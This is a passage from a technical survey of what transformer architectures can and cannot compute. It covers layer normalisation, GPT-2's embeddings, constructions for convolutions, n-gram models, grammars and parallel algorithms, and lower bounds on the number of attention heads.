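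$$N(N-1)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}<1,\qquad\text{for which } m\ge\frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln N\text{ is enough.}$$

| What needs a vector | One-hot width | Yang and colleagues' formula | Enough for suitable vectors to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 positions | 1,024 | 1,464 | 444 |
| 1 million positions | 1,000,000 | 2,786 | 885 |
| GPT-2's tokens and positions | 51,281 | 2,216 | 695 |
| GPT-2's token-position pairs and a start token | 51,463,169 | 3,543 | 1,137 |

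The formula saves width over one-hot vectors only beyond about 1,540 positions. The last column shows that nearly orthogonal vectors for all of GPT-2's tokens and positions would fit into the 768 dimensions of its smallest version. However, readout errors add up. In $e_t+p_i$, the position vector can change the token's readout by at most $\tfrac14$, but four unwanted vectors could together make an absent token look fully present.

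### Bounded positions and exact arithmetic

Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that if the position vectors are bounded, every number in the network stays below a fixed limit, whatever the input length. A single number format then covers the whole range. But because of this limit, the network cannot store an unlimited count $C$ directly. It typically stores $C/n$ or $C/i$ instead, and the stored values of neighbouring counts get closer together as the input grows.

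Layer normalisation can separate them again. If every coordinate has absolute value at least $\delta$, a feed-forward layer can clip them all to $\pm\delta$, and normalising the result gives $\pm1$, however small $\delta$ is. This works only if the normalisation adds no constant to the variance. With the usual constant of $10^{-5}$, a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$ becomes about 0.0003 instead of 1.

Exact arithmetic can also hide how much a construction stores, because one real number can hold a whole sentence, with each token as a digit in base $V$. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every integer exactly only up to about 16.8 million. That is enough for one GPT-2 token but not for an ordered pair, since there are about 2.5 billion pairs. A bound on width therefore limits how much a construction can store only if precision is also bounded.

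### Layer normalisation

Current transformers normalise each vector before an attention layer reads it. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, analyse what this does to a head that should use only position. With a normalisation that divides by the vector's length, a matrix $D_p$ that isolates position returns

$$D_p\,\frac{e_t+p_i}{\lVert e_t+p_i\rVert}=\frac{p_i}{\lVert e_t+p_i\rVert}.$$

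When embeddings are normalised, a head that reads only position can remove the token from the numerator, but the token still affects the result through the norm in the denominator. Without normalisation, heads can use different kinds of information independently if the subspaces that hold them are linearly independent. Menary and colleagues prove that, with normalisation, the subspaces must also be orthogonal and the vector representing each kind of information must have a constant length.

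One-hot tokens and positions in separate blocks satisfy this condition at first, because every vector has length $\sqrt2$. Writing to free coordinates breaks it. Once position 4 holds "man" minus "bites", its vector has length 2, and a later head that is meant to attend to position 4 gives it only 71% of the intended score. If there are 1,000 positions, the intended score is 9 and all other scores are 0, the attention weight on position 4 falls from 89% to 37%. A fixed multiplier cannot correct this, because when positions 2 and 3 contain the same word, the difference is zero and the length stays at $\sqrt2$.

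Storing $(x,-x)$ instead of $x$ makes the mean 0, but layer normalization still divides by a scale that varies with the values. For true-or-false values, using $(1,-1)$ for false and $(-1,1)$ for true solves both problems. A stream made only of these pairs always has mean 0 and variance 1, and a layer can change false to true by adding $(-2,2)$. This encoding doubles the width of the stream and requires every update to be exact.

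Normalisation can change the lengths of token vectors, but under mild conditions it keeps linearly independent vectors independent. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that it preserves the rank of a set of vectors if it adds no bias and the all-ones vector lies outside their span. A full set of $d$ one-hot vectors in $d$ dimensions violates the second condition. Subtracting the means makes those vectors add up to zero, so they are no longer independent.

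Trained networks tolerate some variation in vector length. Menary and colleagues trained models to add numbers and then changed the lengths of the models' vectors by up to 10%. In about 1% of cases, an attention head that had concentrated on one token switched to another.

Leaving layer normalisation out of a proof seems less serious given the results of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the variable standard deviation in GPT-2 with a fixed number, one normalisation at a time, fine-tuning the model in between. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between positions, which pushes the model towards the constant lengths that Menary and colleagues' theorem requires. Prediction loss on held-out web text was 0.067 higher than in an ordinary fine-tuned copy for the smallest GPT-2, and 0.014 to 0.025 higher for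 the three larger ones. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) fades the normalisation out gradually and reaches losses in the same range.

So weights without layer normalisation can do nearly everything that GPT-2's original weights do on typical text. But the original weights still depend on it, and removing every normalisation at once wrecks the model. Even the gradual method left the largest GPT-2 with very large losses on a few unusual sequences. Baroni and colleagues also measured each head's direct effect on the prediction in the original small model, and found that estimates that treated the normalisation scale as fixed were wrong by 49% of the average effect.

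### GPT-2's token and position vectors

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. The small model has 65 times as many tokens as embedding dimensions, so its token embeddings cannot be linearly independent. They almost certainly span the whole space. If they do, any matrix that leaves every token embedding unchanged also leaves the position vectors unchanged, so it cannot remove position.

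An approximate version is possible because the position vectors have a simple structure. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged GPT-2's internal vectors at each position over 6,400 text samples and subtracted the overall mean. In most layers, the averages form a smooth, often spiral curve. They occupy only about 11 or 12 dimensions, and the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the pattern of dot products between them.

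A value matrix can therefore erase position by deleting about 12 of the 768 dimensions. If token vectors are not concentrated in those directions, each loses about $12/768\approx1.6\%$ of its squared length. But because the curve is smooth, a head that must single out one position has only a small gap between that position's score and its neighbors' scores.

Song and Zhong also found that the position averages are nearly orthogonal to the average vectors of whole texts, with a mean cosine of about 0.05, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in 768 dimensions. In Llama 2, which uses rotary encodings, the mean cosine was between 0.19 and 0.32. Orthogonality to text averages is a weaker property than orthogonality to individual tokens, because averaging over a text removes most of what distinguishes its words.

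*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence about individual tokens by analysing the first attention layer of GPT-2 small directly from its weights. On average, the covariance between token and position vectors was 46 times smaller in magnitude than the variance of the token vectors. The paper also splits each attention score into parts that depend on the tokens, on the positions or on both. The parts that depend on both had little influence on attention. One positional part rises almost linearly with the source position and another oscillates, and together they favour nearby tokens.

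Layer normalisation still makes the strength of the position signal depend on the token, because it divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. Kamoda and colleagues found that rarer tokens have embeddings with higher variance, so the position signal is weaker at a rare word than at a common one. The first position vector also has exceptionally high variance, so normalisation shrinks the score for that position more than the others. When the unnormalised score is negative, this brings it closer to zero and raises it above the others, which draws attention to the first token.

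### More features than dimensions

Constructions usually give every variable its own coordinates. Trained networks may represent far more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction) than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes extracting millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. That is many times the model's width, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal, but many could be almost parallel. The count alone therefore does not establish the conclusion in *Representational Capacity* (2026) that the directions must be nearly orthogonal.

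Small artificial networks exhibit superposition, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis for large language models. GPT-2's token embeddings are certainly in superposition, because there are far more of them than dimensions.

Under superposition, a head that copies the subspace containing the token also copies part of every other feature that overlaps with that subspace. Two heads that compute $x_3-x_2$ subtract the words along with everything else the network has stored at positions 2 and 3, such as grammar or topic.

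If each position has $k$ other active features of length 1 in random directions, reading one feature from the difference has a typical error of about $\sqrt{2k/768}$. For $k=10$ the error is 0.16, which a feed-forward layer that rounds at one half will usually remove. For $k=100$ it is 0.51, and rounding will often give the wrong answer. Constructions can therefore still work under superposition if few features are active at once, but their results are approximate rather than exact.

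*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features one layer can store, and the next layer can read linearly, grows exponentially with the first layer's width. The proof covers a single pair of layers, and it is still an open question how many layers can work together in this way.

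## Theorems proved by routing tokens by position

Positional heads can gather the tokens a computation needs, but another part of the network has to compute with them. In some of the theorems below, value matrices do this. In others, a feed-forward layer acts as a lookup table, which can be enormous.

### Convolution

A convolution replaces each pixel of an image with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights everywhere. For a window of $K\times K$ pixels,

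$$y_q=\sum_{\delta}W_\delta\,x_{q+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ runs over the $K^2$ offsets in the window and $W_\delta$ is a matrix that acts on the numbers stored at each pixel. This already looks like an attention layer with one head per offset and $W_\delta$ as the value-output matrix. Subtracting each token's predecessor from it is the same operation in one dimension, with the matrices $I$ and $-I$.

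Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that one attention layer with $K^2$ heads and no feed-forward layer can express any $K\times K$ convolution, provided each head has at least as many dimensions as the output has channels. The head for offset $\Delta$ uses a two-dimensional version of the quadratic score, $-\alpha\lVert\delta-\Delta\rVert^2$ plus a constant. This score needs only three position coordinates.

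In real arithmetic, this construction becomes exact only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest that $\alpha=46$ gives hard attention in 32-bit arithmetic, but the neighbours' weights don't round to zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 104.

One more head makes the convolution exact with finite scores. Suppose the image has $T$ pixels, and each head gives its target the score $\ln(1+cT)$ and every other pixel 0. By the exact-copy formula, each head then needs a uniform head $U$ subtracted from it, but the uniform heads merge into one:

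$$\sum_\delta\Big[\big(1+\tfrac1c\big)P_\delta-\tfrac1cU\Big]XW_\delta^\top=\sum_\delta\big(1+\tfrac1c\big)P_\delta XW_\delta^\top-\tfrac1c\,UX\Big(\sum_\delta W_\delta\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

This takes $K^2+1$ heads, a table of scores in place of the three coordinates, and a border of zeros around the image so that edge pixels have valid targets.

Image transformers usually read square patches instead of single pixels. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that $K^2$ heads are optimal for pixels, but that patches of $P\times P$ pixels need only

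$$\Big(2\Big\lceil\frac{K-1}{2P}\Big\rceil+1\Big)^2$$

heads. With $16\times16$ patches, nine heads can therefore handle any window up to $33\times33$, which would take 1,089 heads on pixels. The window never reaches beyond the adjacent patches, and the value matrices sort out the pixels inside each patch.

### n-gram language models

An n-gram model predicts the next token from the last $n-1$ tokens, using a fixed table of probabilities. Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for every n-gram model, some one-layer transformer with $n-1$ heads and hard attention assigns each string the same probability as the n-gram model does.

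The heads attend $0,1,\dots,n-2$ places back and copy the tokens there into separate blocks. Position $t$ has the code $(\sqrt{1/t},\sqrt{1-1/t})$, a point on the unit circle. The head for offset $h$ uses the code of $t$ as its query and the code of $j+h$ as its key, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only at $j=t-h$. The published indices point one place too far back, but this is easy to fix. The same weights work for every length, but the highest score exceeds the next highest by only about $1/(8t^3)$, or about $10^{-10}$ at position 1,000, so softmax would need enormous queries to separate them.

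A feed-forward layer then has one hidden unit for each possible history. For a trigram model, the unit for "dog bites" computes

$$\max(0,\ x_{\text{dog}}+x_{\text{bites}}-1),$$

reading "dog" from the block for one place back and "bites" from the block for the current token. It outputs 1 for that history and 0 for all others. The output matrix has a column for each history, containing the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, and the final softmax turns them back into probabilities. Probabilities of zero require entries of $-\infty$.

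The attention heads therefore only fetch the key to a table that is the n-gram model. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the table has $V^{n-1}$ columns. A trigram model with GPT-2's vocabulary would need 2.5 billion hidden units and about $10^{14}$ output weights. The residual stream before the table is much narrower, with width proportional to $nV$.

Svete and Cotterell also give constructions with fewer heads:

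- **One head in each of $n-1$ layers.** Every head copies from the previous position and moves what it finds one block along. At "man" in "dog bites man", the stream holds man and bites after one layer, and man, bites and dog after two.
- **One head in one layer.** The head averages the last $n-1$ tokens, whose embeddings at position $j$ carry the factor $10^{-j}$. After rescaling, the history abaa becomes 0.1011 for a and 0.0100 for b. A feed-forward network with $n-1$ layers extracts the digits. The number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the text, and in 32-bit arithmetic the factor reaches zero after about 45 positions.

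Both still need the full table. The residual stream already contains the current token, so $n-2$ heads or $n-2$ layers would be enough for $n\ge3$. Svete and Cotterell conclude that nobody can tell whether a network has learned an n-gram model just by checking which positions its individual heads attend to.

Svete and Cotterell also prove the result for $n-1$ heads with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give weights of exactly zero, so hard attention isn't essential. Sparsemax puts all the weight on one position when the gap between the top two scores is at least 1. The quadratic score from earlier has a gap of exactly 1, so it would work without scaling.

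### Grammars of bounded depth

An n-gram table needs a separate entry for every history, even when two histories have the same grammatical structure. Nandakumar and colleagues use that structure to keep their tables small.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. A sentence begins as the symbol S, and the rules expand it until only words remain. The expansions form a tree with S at the top and the words at the bottom. Nandakumar and colleagues require every path from S to a word to have the same length $d$, the depth of the grammar, and all rules for a given symbol to produce the same number of symbols. Let $c$ be the number of possible tree shapes, ignoring labels, $B$ the largest number of symbols that one rule produces, and $M$ the largest number of rules at any level of the tree.

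For every $\varepsilon>0$, the theorem guarantees a transformer that assigns a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ to words that cannot come next. The transformer has $d$ transformer blocks of width $cd$, followed by $5d+7$ feed-forward layers with at most $4cBM^2$ neurons each. Each block has $c$ heads, and each head carries a single number.

Each head belongs to one tree shape. The shape determines the positions where every phrase begins and ends, so a positional head can find them. The attention maps are written in directly as tables, without softmax. Each row has at most $B$ non-zero entries and can be all zeros, so a head can output nothing at positions where it isn't needed.

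#### One sentence through the layers

Here is a small grammar of depth 2, in which the verb must agree with the subject:

$$S\to N_sV_sN_s\mid N_sV_sN_p\mid N_pV_pN_s\mid N_pV_pN_p$$
$$N_s\to\text{the dog}\qquad N_p\to\text{the dogs}\qquad V_s\to\text{bites}\qquad V_p\to\text{bite}$$

It has only one shape, so each block has one head. The words *the*, *dog*, *dogs*, *bites* and *bite* have the numbers 1 to 5, and the symbols $N_s,N_p,V_s,V_p$ have the numbers 1 to 4. Any codes and attention weights work if different sequences always produce different numbers. The input is "the dogs bite the dog".

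In block 1, the head at positions 2 and 5 reads the previous word with weight 10, and the residual adds the current word, so "The dogs" becomes $10\cdot1+3=13$. Because 13 matches $N_p$, the feed-forward layer writes 2 into the phrase coordinate and clears the word coordinate. An unfinished phrase stays in the word coordinate.

In block 2, the head collects the phrases finished so far, in order. At position 4 it reads positions 2 and 3 with weights 10 and 1, which gives $10\cdot2+4=24$, the code for $N_pV_p$.

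| | the | dogs | bite | the | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word code | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| After attention in block 1 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Word and phrase coordinates after block 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Word and phrase coordinates after block 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 24 | 1, 24 | 0, 241 |

The remaining feed-forward layers work down from the top of the tree, at each position separately. At position 2, the code 2 means $N_p$ is finished. Only $V_p$ can follow, so the next word must be "bite", not "bites". At position 4, $N_s$ or $N_p$ can follow $N_pV_p$. Since "the" has already appeared, the next word is "dog" or "dogs".

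At position 3, both $N_s$ and $N_p$ can follow and both begin with "the", so the lookup counts "the" twice. Further neurons turn every positive count into 1. The output layer then multiplies the resulting 0s and 1s by a large number $\alpha$. At position 4, two words are allowed and three are not, so the forbidden words together get probability $3/(2e^\alpha+3)$, which is about 0.00007 for $\alpha=10$.

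This stage takes two layers to clean up the codes and five for each level, so the proof uses only $5d+2$ of the $5d+7$ layers. When there are several shapes, the network parses the input according to all of them in parallel. If the words do not fit a shape, the codes for that shape match no table entry and add nothing to the output.

#### What the bounds depend on

The tables in this construction store the grammar's rules rather than its sentences. Suppose a grammar of depth 6 has ten symbols per level below S, every symbol has two rules, and every rule produces two symbols. Every sentence then has 64 words and the same parse tree shape. If no two rules produce the same pair of symbols, the grammar generates $2^{63}\approx9\times10^{18}$ sentences. For this grammar, the construction needs 37 feed-forward layers with at most 3,200 neurons each.

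The weak point is the number of shapes, because every block needs a head for each one. If each of ten noun phrases can have two or three words, there are 1,024 shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $c$ makes their bounds loose for real text. A head that computed phrase boundaries from the words themselves would not need a separate copy for every shape.

The proof also assumes that a symbol's children determine the symbol, which is false for many grammars. For example, "bite" can be a noun or a verb. For such a grammar, the network would have to store the set of possible parents, and the number of such sets can grow from level to level, so the theorem's size bounds no longer follow.

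Some smaller problems are easy to fix. Nandakumar and colleagues allow $M$ neurons for the lookup in each transformer block, but unfinished phrases and separate shapes also need entries, which raises the count to at most about $cBM$. The statement also needs a start token for the empty prefix and an end token for finished sentences, after which every word is forbidden.

With softmax, the heads would have to imitate the tables by attending very sharply, as in the n-gram construction. Nandakumar and colleagues note that the head dimension would then grow in proportion to the context length. Any attention that leaked to other positions would also shift the codes, so the shift would have to stay within the tolerance of the lookup tables.

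#### The claim about linear representations

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent properties of their input as directions in the residual stream, so a linear map can recover them. Nandakumar and colleagues argue that their construction supports the hypothesis because an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) can separate the grammatical symbols.

The transformer blocks provide a separate coordinate for each shape and level. A linear map can isolate the code for a level, but the symbols at that level are different numbers on the same axis. If the codes are 1, 2 and 3, for example, no linear threshold accepts 2 and rejects both 1 and 3. Only the later feed-forward layers give each symbol its own coordinate.

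Storing $k^2$ next to each code $k$ would fix this but double the width. The function $2qk-k^2$ is then linear in the stored values. Like the quadratic score, it equals $q^2$ for the symbol with code $q$ and at most $q^2-1$ for every other symbol, so a threshold between those two values accepts only that symbol. But whoever writes the weights chooses this layout, so the theorem shows that a linear layout is possible and gives little evidence about whether trained networks, with their features in superposition, use one.

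### Algorithms with fixed communication

The grammar construction uses positional heads because the shape of the tree determines where everything is. Many parallel algorithms also have a fixed pattern of communication. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers in which the queries and keys of every layer depend only on position.

Finding the smallest of $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ such layers with two heads each. In every layer, a position reads its own number and one other, and the feed-forward layer keeps the smaller:

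$$\min(a,b)=a-\max(0,\,a-b).$$

For 7, 3, 9, 4, 6, 1, 8, 5, the surviving numbers are 3, 4, 1, 5, then 3, 1, and finally 1. A content-based head can find the minimum in one layer, but only approximately, because softmax also gives weight to the other numbers.

Sorting works in a similar way. Neighbours compare their numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order, alternating between the pairs that start at odd positions and those that start at even ones. From 4 3 2 1, the rounds produce

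$$3\,4\,1\,2,\quad 3\,1\,4\,2,\quad 1\,3\,2\,4,\quad 1\,2\,3\,4.$$

This takes $n$ rounds, whereas Back de Luca and colleagues give $n-1$. The example also shows that fixed attention maps can move numbers to positions that depend on the data. The heads pair the same positions for every input, and the feed-forward layers determine which number each position keeps.

Back de Luca and colleagues' main theorem covers Massively Parallel Computation, a general model of parallel computing in which $N$ machines each have a memory of size $s$. In every round, the machines compute on their stored data and then send one another messages, and the data may determine which machines receive them. They prove that a positional transformer with $N+1$ positions, $2R\lceil\log_2N\rceil$ layers and $2s$ heads per layer can approximate any $R$-round computation in this model as closely as desired.

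The proof routes messages through a Beneš network, a fixed wiring pattern from telephone switching. Each machine has a binary number, and at each step it connects to itself and to the machine whose number differs from its own in one particular digit. Each message carries its destination, and local computation sorts the messages along the way. With 1,024 machines, one round of free communication takes 20 layers of fixed communication.

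The theorem puts no limit on the size of the feed-forward layers, which approximate whatever each machine computes. It therefore measures precisely how much communication is needed, but not how much computation.

### What the induction pattern requires

If a sequence contains "dog bites" and later "dog" again, a simple way to continue is to find the earlier "dog" and output the word that followed it. Interpretability researchers call this the induction pattern. The relevant position depends on the words, so a fixed attention map cannot point to it.

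In a causal network with only positional heads, the last position would have to receive the answers for every possible last token. Earlier positions have no access to the last token, and the attention weights don't depend on it, so they send the last position the same information whichever token is there. If the context contains $m$ different words, each followed by one of $V$ tokens, this information must distinguish $V^m$ cases. That takes $m\log_2V$ bits, or about 780 for 50 words and GPT-2's vocabulary. A content-based head only has to fetch the 16 bits that identify one token.

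Without a causal mask, positional heads can solve the task. One head copies the question, which is the last token of the sequence, to every position, and another gives each position the token before it. Feed-forward layers then compare the two copies, which a content-based head would do with its attention scores. If the copies match, the feed-forward layers write the position's own token into an empty block. The last position then averages these blocks with uniform attention. Back de Luca and colleagues, whose networks have no mask, found that trained positional transformers still did badly on a task with several such lookups in a row, although their theorem covers that task.

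### Predicting Markov chains from context

The usual solution combines both kinds of head. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) apply it to sequences from Markov chains of order $k$, where the last $k$ symbols determine the probabilities of the next one. An n-gram model has the same form with $n=k+1$, but here the network isn't given the probabilities and has to estimate them by finding earlier occurrences of the last $k$ symbols and counting what followed.

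For $k=1$, two layers with one head each are enough. The positional head in layer 1 copies each token's predecessor into a free block. In layer 2, the query is the current token, and each position's key is its copied predecessor and its value is its own token. If the current token is "dog", and "dog" has occurred three times before, followed twice by "bites" and once by "barks", the head divides its attention equally between those three followers and outputs $\tfrac23$ for "bites" and $\tfrac13$ for "barks". With $S$ symbols, the width is $3S+2$. The construction has no feed-forward layer because the context serves as the table.

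For larger $k$, the content-based layer must compare $k$ symbols at once, and positional heads have to gather them first. Rajaraman and colleagues give three ways to do this:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Width | How the network gathers the symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$ in the first, 1 in the second | $(k+2)S+k+1$ | One head for each offset |
| $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil+1$ | 1 | at most $2k(S+1)+S$ | Offsets 1, 2, 4, …, doubling the window each time |
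| 3, with layer normalisation | 1 | proportional to $S$ | One head adds the symbols with weights 1, 2, 4, … |

The published theorem has one fewer layer in the second row. That count can't be right, because for $k=1$ a single layer would have to both copy the predecessors and compare them. It would also contradict the lower bound Rajaraman and colleagues prove for such networks.

In the three-layer version, the weighted sum records the order of the symbols as binary digits, like the shared block with factors 1, 2 and 4. The network then has to find earlier positions with the same sum, but an ordinary dot product can give a different sum a higher score. For example, if the last two symbols give the sum $(2,1)$, an earlier $(2,1)$ scores 5 and an earlier $(3,0)$ scores 6.

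Layer normalisation solves this by scaling every sum to length 1, so identical sums score 1 and different sums score less. In the example, the wrong match now scores $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$. Different sums never point in the same direction, because the coordinates of every sum add up to the same total.

The construction with normalisation needs more numerical precision. For $k=8$, the sums $(255,0)$ and $(254,1)$ differ in a single symbol, and their normalised dot product is only $8\times10^{-6}$ below 1. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that about $\log T+k$ bits per number are enough for an error of order $1/T$ on a sequence of length $T$. The versions without normalisation need about $\log T$ bits.

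### Where the work is done

These theorems count layers and heads in similar ways, but they leave very different amounts of work to the feed-forward layers:

| Target | Attention layers and heads | What the feed-forward layers contain |
|---|---|---|
| $K\times K$ convolution | 1 layer, $K^2$ heads | Nothing |
| n-gram model | 1 layer, $n-1$ heads | A table of all $V^{n-1}$ histories |
| Grammar of depth $d$ | $d$ layers, $c$ heads each | Tables of rules, with at most $4cBM^2$ neurons per later layer |
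| Parallel algorithm with $R$ rounds | $2R\lceil\log_2N\rceil$ layers, $2s$ heads each | All local computation, with no size limit |
| Markov chain of order $k$, from context | 2 layers, $k$ positional heads and 1 content-based head | Nothing |

Without its table, the n-gram network has the last few tokens but cannot predict anything from them. The Markov network needs no table, but it can only predict after histories that have already occurred in the sequence.

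*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) constructs attention-only transformers whose internal weights are fixed and all 0 or 1. With a suitable embedding matrix, a single such network exactly reproduces any attention-only transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same head size, for every input length. The embedding contains the precomputed results of applying the target's matrices along each path through its heads, and the fixed weights only move blocks of coordinates to where the next layer reads them.

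With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers there are $H^L$ paths, so the construction needs a huge width. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, it needs about $8\times10^{15}$ coordinates. Liu and colleagues also prove that, at widths of this order, random internal weights work just as well with probability 1.

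## How many heads are needed, and what cannot be built

One working set of weights proves that a transformer can compute a function. Failing to find such weights proves nothing, however long the search. The claim that no weights work is

$$\forall\,\theta\ \ \exists\,x\in D:\quad T_\theta(x)\neq f(x).$$

An impossibility proof covers infinitely many networks, and each may fail on a different input. The proof therefore has to use a property that all of them share and the target function lacks. The result also applies to trained networks, since training can only produce weights from the same set of possible weights.

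An impossibility proof holds only for the architecture it describes. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Hahn proved in 2020 that no fixed-depth transformer can compute parity if each head attends to a single position, as Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) recount in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. Two years later, Chiang and Cholak wrote down a two-layer softmax transformer that computes it.

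### One head is one fraction

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked how many heads a single attention layer needs to compute a given function of $n$ bits. In their model, a fixed query token follows the bits, and a linear readout at that token outputs 1 if its value exceeds a threshold. The model has unlimited width and exact arithmetic, but no feed-forward layer or layer normalisation.

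Take one head. The vector at position $i$ is $e_0+p_i+x_i(e_1-e_0)$, where $x_i$ is the bit. The query is the same for every input, so the score has the form $\kappa_i+a x_i$. With $\rho_i=e^{\kappa_i}$ and $\alpha=e^a$, its exponential is

$$\rho_i\,\alpha^{x_i}=\rho_i\big(1+(\alpha-1)x_i\big),$$

because $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The number that the readout gets from position $i$ is $m_i+\beta x_i$. Multiplying it by the exponential gives another function of a single bit, and every function of a single bit is affine. Summing over positions therefore gives an affine numerator and an affine denominator, and the whole layer computes

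$$S(x)=c+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{N_h(x)}{D_h(x)},\qquad D_h(x)>0.$$

In a positional head, the bits don't affect the attention weights, so $\alpha=1$ and the denominator is constant. The sum of any number of positional heads is therefore an affine function of the bits. With a linear readout, these heads can compute only linear threshold functions, which output 1 when $\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_i x_i>0$. These functions include AND, OR and majority, but not parity.

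A single content-based head has the same limit, because the sign of $c+N/D$ is the sign of $cD+N$, which is affine. Conversely, one head can compute any linear threshold function by dividing $\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_i x_i$ by $1+\sum_i x_i$. The difference appears when several content-based heads have different denominators.

### XOR by hand

Two-bit parity is called XOR. If one head computed it, the affine function $L=cD+N$ would be positive at 01 and 10 but not at 00 or 11. Every affine function satisfies

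$$L(00)+L(11)=L(01)+L(10).$$

The left side would be at most zero and the right side positive, so no choice of weights works.

Two heads are enough. Let both have value 1 at the query token and 0 at the bits, so that each head's output is simply the attention weight the query token gives itself. In head A, the scores are $\ln2$ for the query token, 0 for a zero and $\ln5$ for a one. Head B has $\ln3$ in place of $\ln5$. If the input contains $z$ ones, the outputs are

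$$A=\frac{2}{2+(2-z)+5z}=\frac{1}{2(1+z)},\qquad B=\frac{2}{2+(2-z)+3z}=\frac1{2+z}.$$

| Input | A | B | $4B-3A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 or 10 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A threshold of 13/24 gives the right answer in every row. Each head's output falls steadily as ones are added, so the readout needs opposite signs to get a value that rises and then falls. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) describes another solution, in which one head computes AND and the other OR.

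### Heads and polynomial degree

Multiplying $S(x)$ by all $H$ denominators doesn't change its sign and leaves a polynomial of degree at most $H$. The threshold degree of a function is the smallest degree of any polynomial that is positive exactly where the function is 1. A function of threshold degree $T$ therefore needs at least $T$ heads.

For symmetric functions, which depend only on the number of ones $z$, Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the number of heads needed is exactly the number of times the function changes value as $z$ goes from 0 to $n$. For the lower bound, they average the polynomial over all orderings of the bits. The result is a polynomial in $z$ alone, of no higher degree, and it must cross zero at every change. For the upper bound, they choose a polynomial $P$ with a root halfway between the two counts at each of the $C$ changes, then split a fraction into parts:

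$$\frac{P(z)}{(z+r_1)\cdots(z+r_C)}=c+\sum_{h=1}^{C}\frac{d_h}{z+r_h}.$$

Each head supplies one term of the sum. As the number of ones in the input increases, the output of majority changes once, so it needs one head. The output of "exactly three ones out of ten" changes twice and needs two heads, and $n$-bit parity needs $n$. Position encodings don't reduce these numbers.

The count assumes exact arithmetic, and parity needs a lot of precision. For ten bits and $r_h=1,\dots,10$, an input with seven ones produces terms of several hundred thousand that must cancel to leave about $3\times10^{-8}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is not precise enough for this, although other choices of $r_h$ may need less precision.

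Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved the same result for parity with a shorter lower-bound argument. (This is a different Rajaraman from the one behind the Markov-chain constructions.) With $k$ heads, every term of the polynomial is a product of $k$ factors that each depend on at most one bit, so if there are $k+1$ bits, every term is independent of at least one. The proof adds up the polynomial's values over all inputs, with a plus sign for odd parity and a minus sign for even. Flipping a bit that a term doesn't depend on changes the sign but not the term's value, so each term's contributions cancel and the total is zero. If the network computed parity, the total would be positive, so $k$ heads can't compute the parity of $k+1$ bits. The XOR argument above is the case $k=1$.

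Their lower bound allows a separate, arbitrary vector for every combination of token and position, so it holds for every choice of embedding. They also show that if $k$ heads can compute a function of bits at some width, they can compute it with width $2k+1$, so extra width doesn't help either.

Most functions need far more heads than parity does. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads suffice for every function of $n$ bits, and that almost all functions need at least a constant times $2^n/n^2$. The lower bound follows from counting, since $k$ heads can produce at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ functions. Counting doesn't identify any of the hard functions, and finding an explicit natural family that needs exponentially many heads remains an open problem.

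### A function of degree 2 that needs three heads

Threshold degree is only a lower bound for functions that aren't symmetric. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with ten bits, written as two blocks of five signs $s_i$ and $t_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The function is 1 when

$$Q(s,t)=\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j t_j\Big)-3\sum_i s_it_i>0.$$

$Q$ has degree 2 and is never zero. Two heads, however, can't produce every polynomial of degree 2. They produce

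$$(cD_1+N_1)D_2+N_2D_1,$$

which is a sum of two products of affine functions. Collect the coefficients of the terms $s_it_j$ in a $5\times5$ matrix. Each product adds at most 2 to its rank, so the rank is at most 4.

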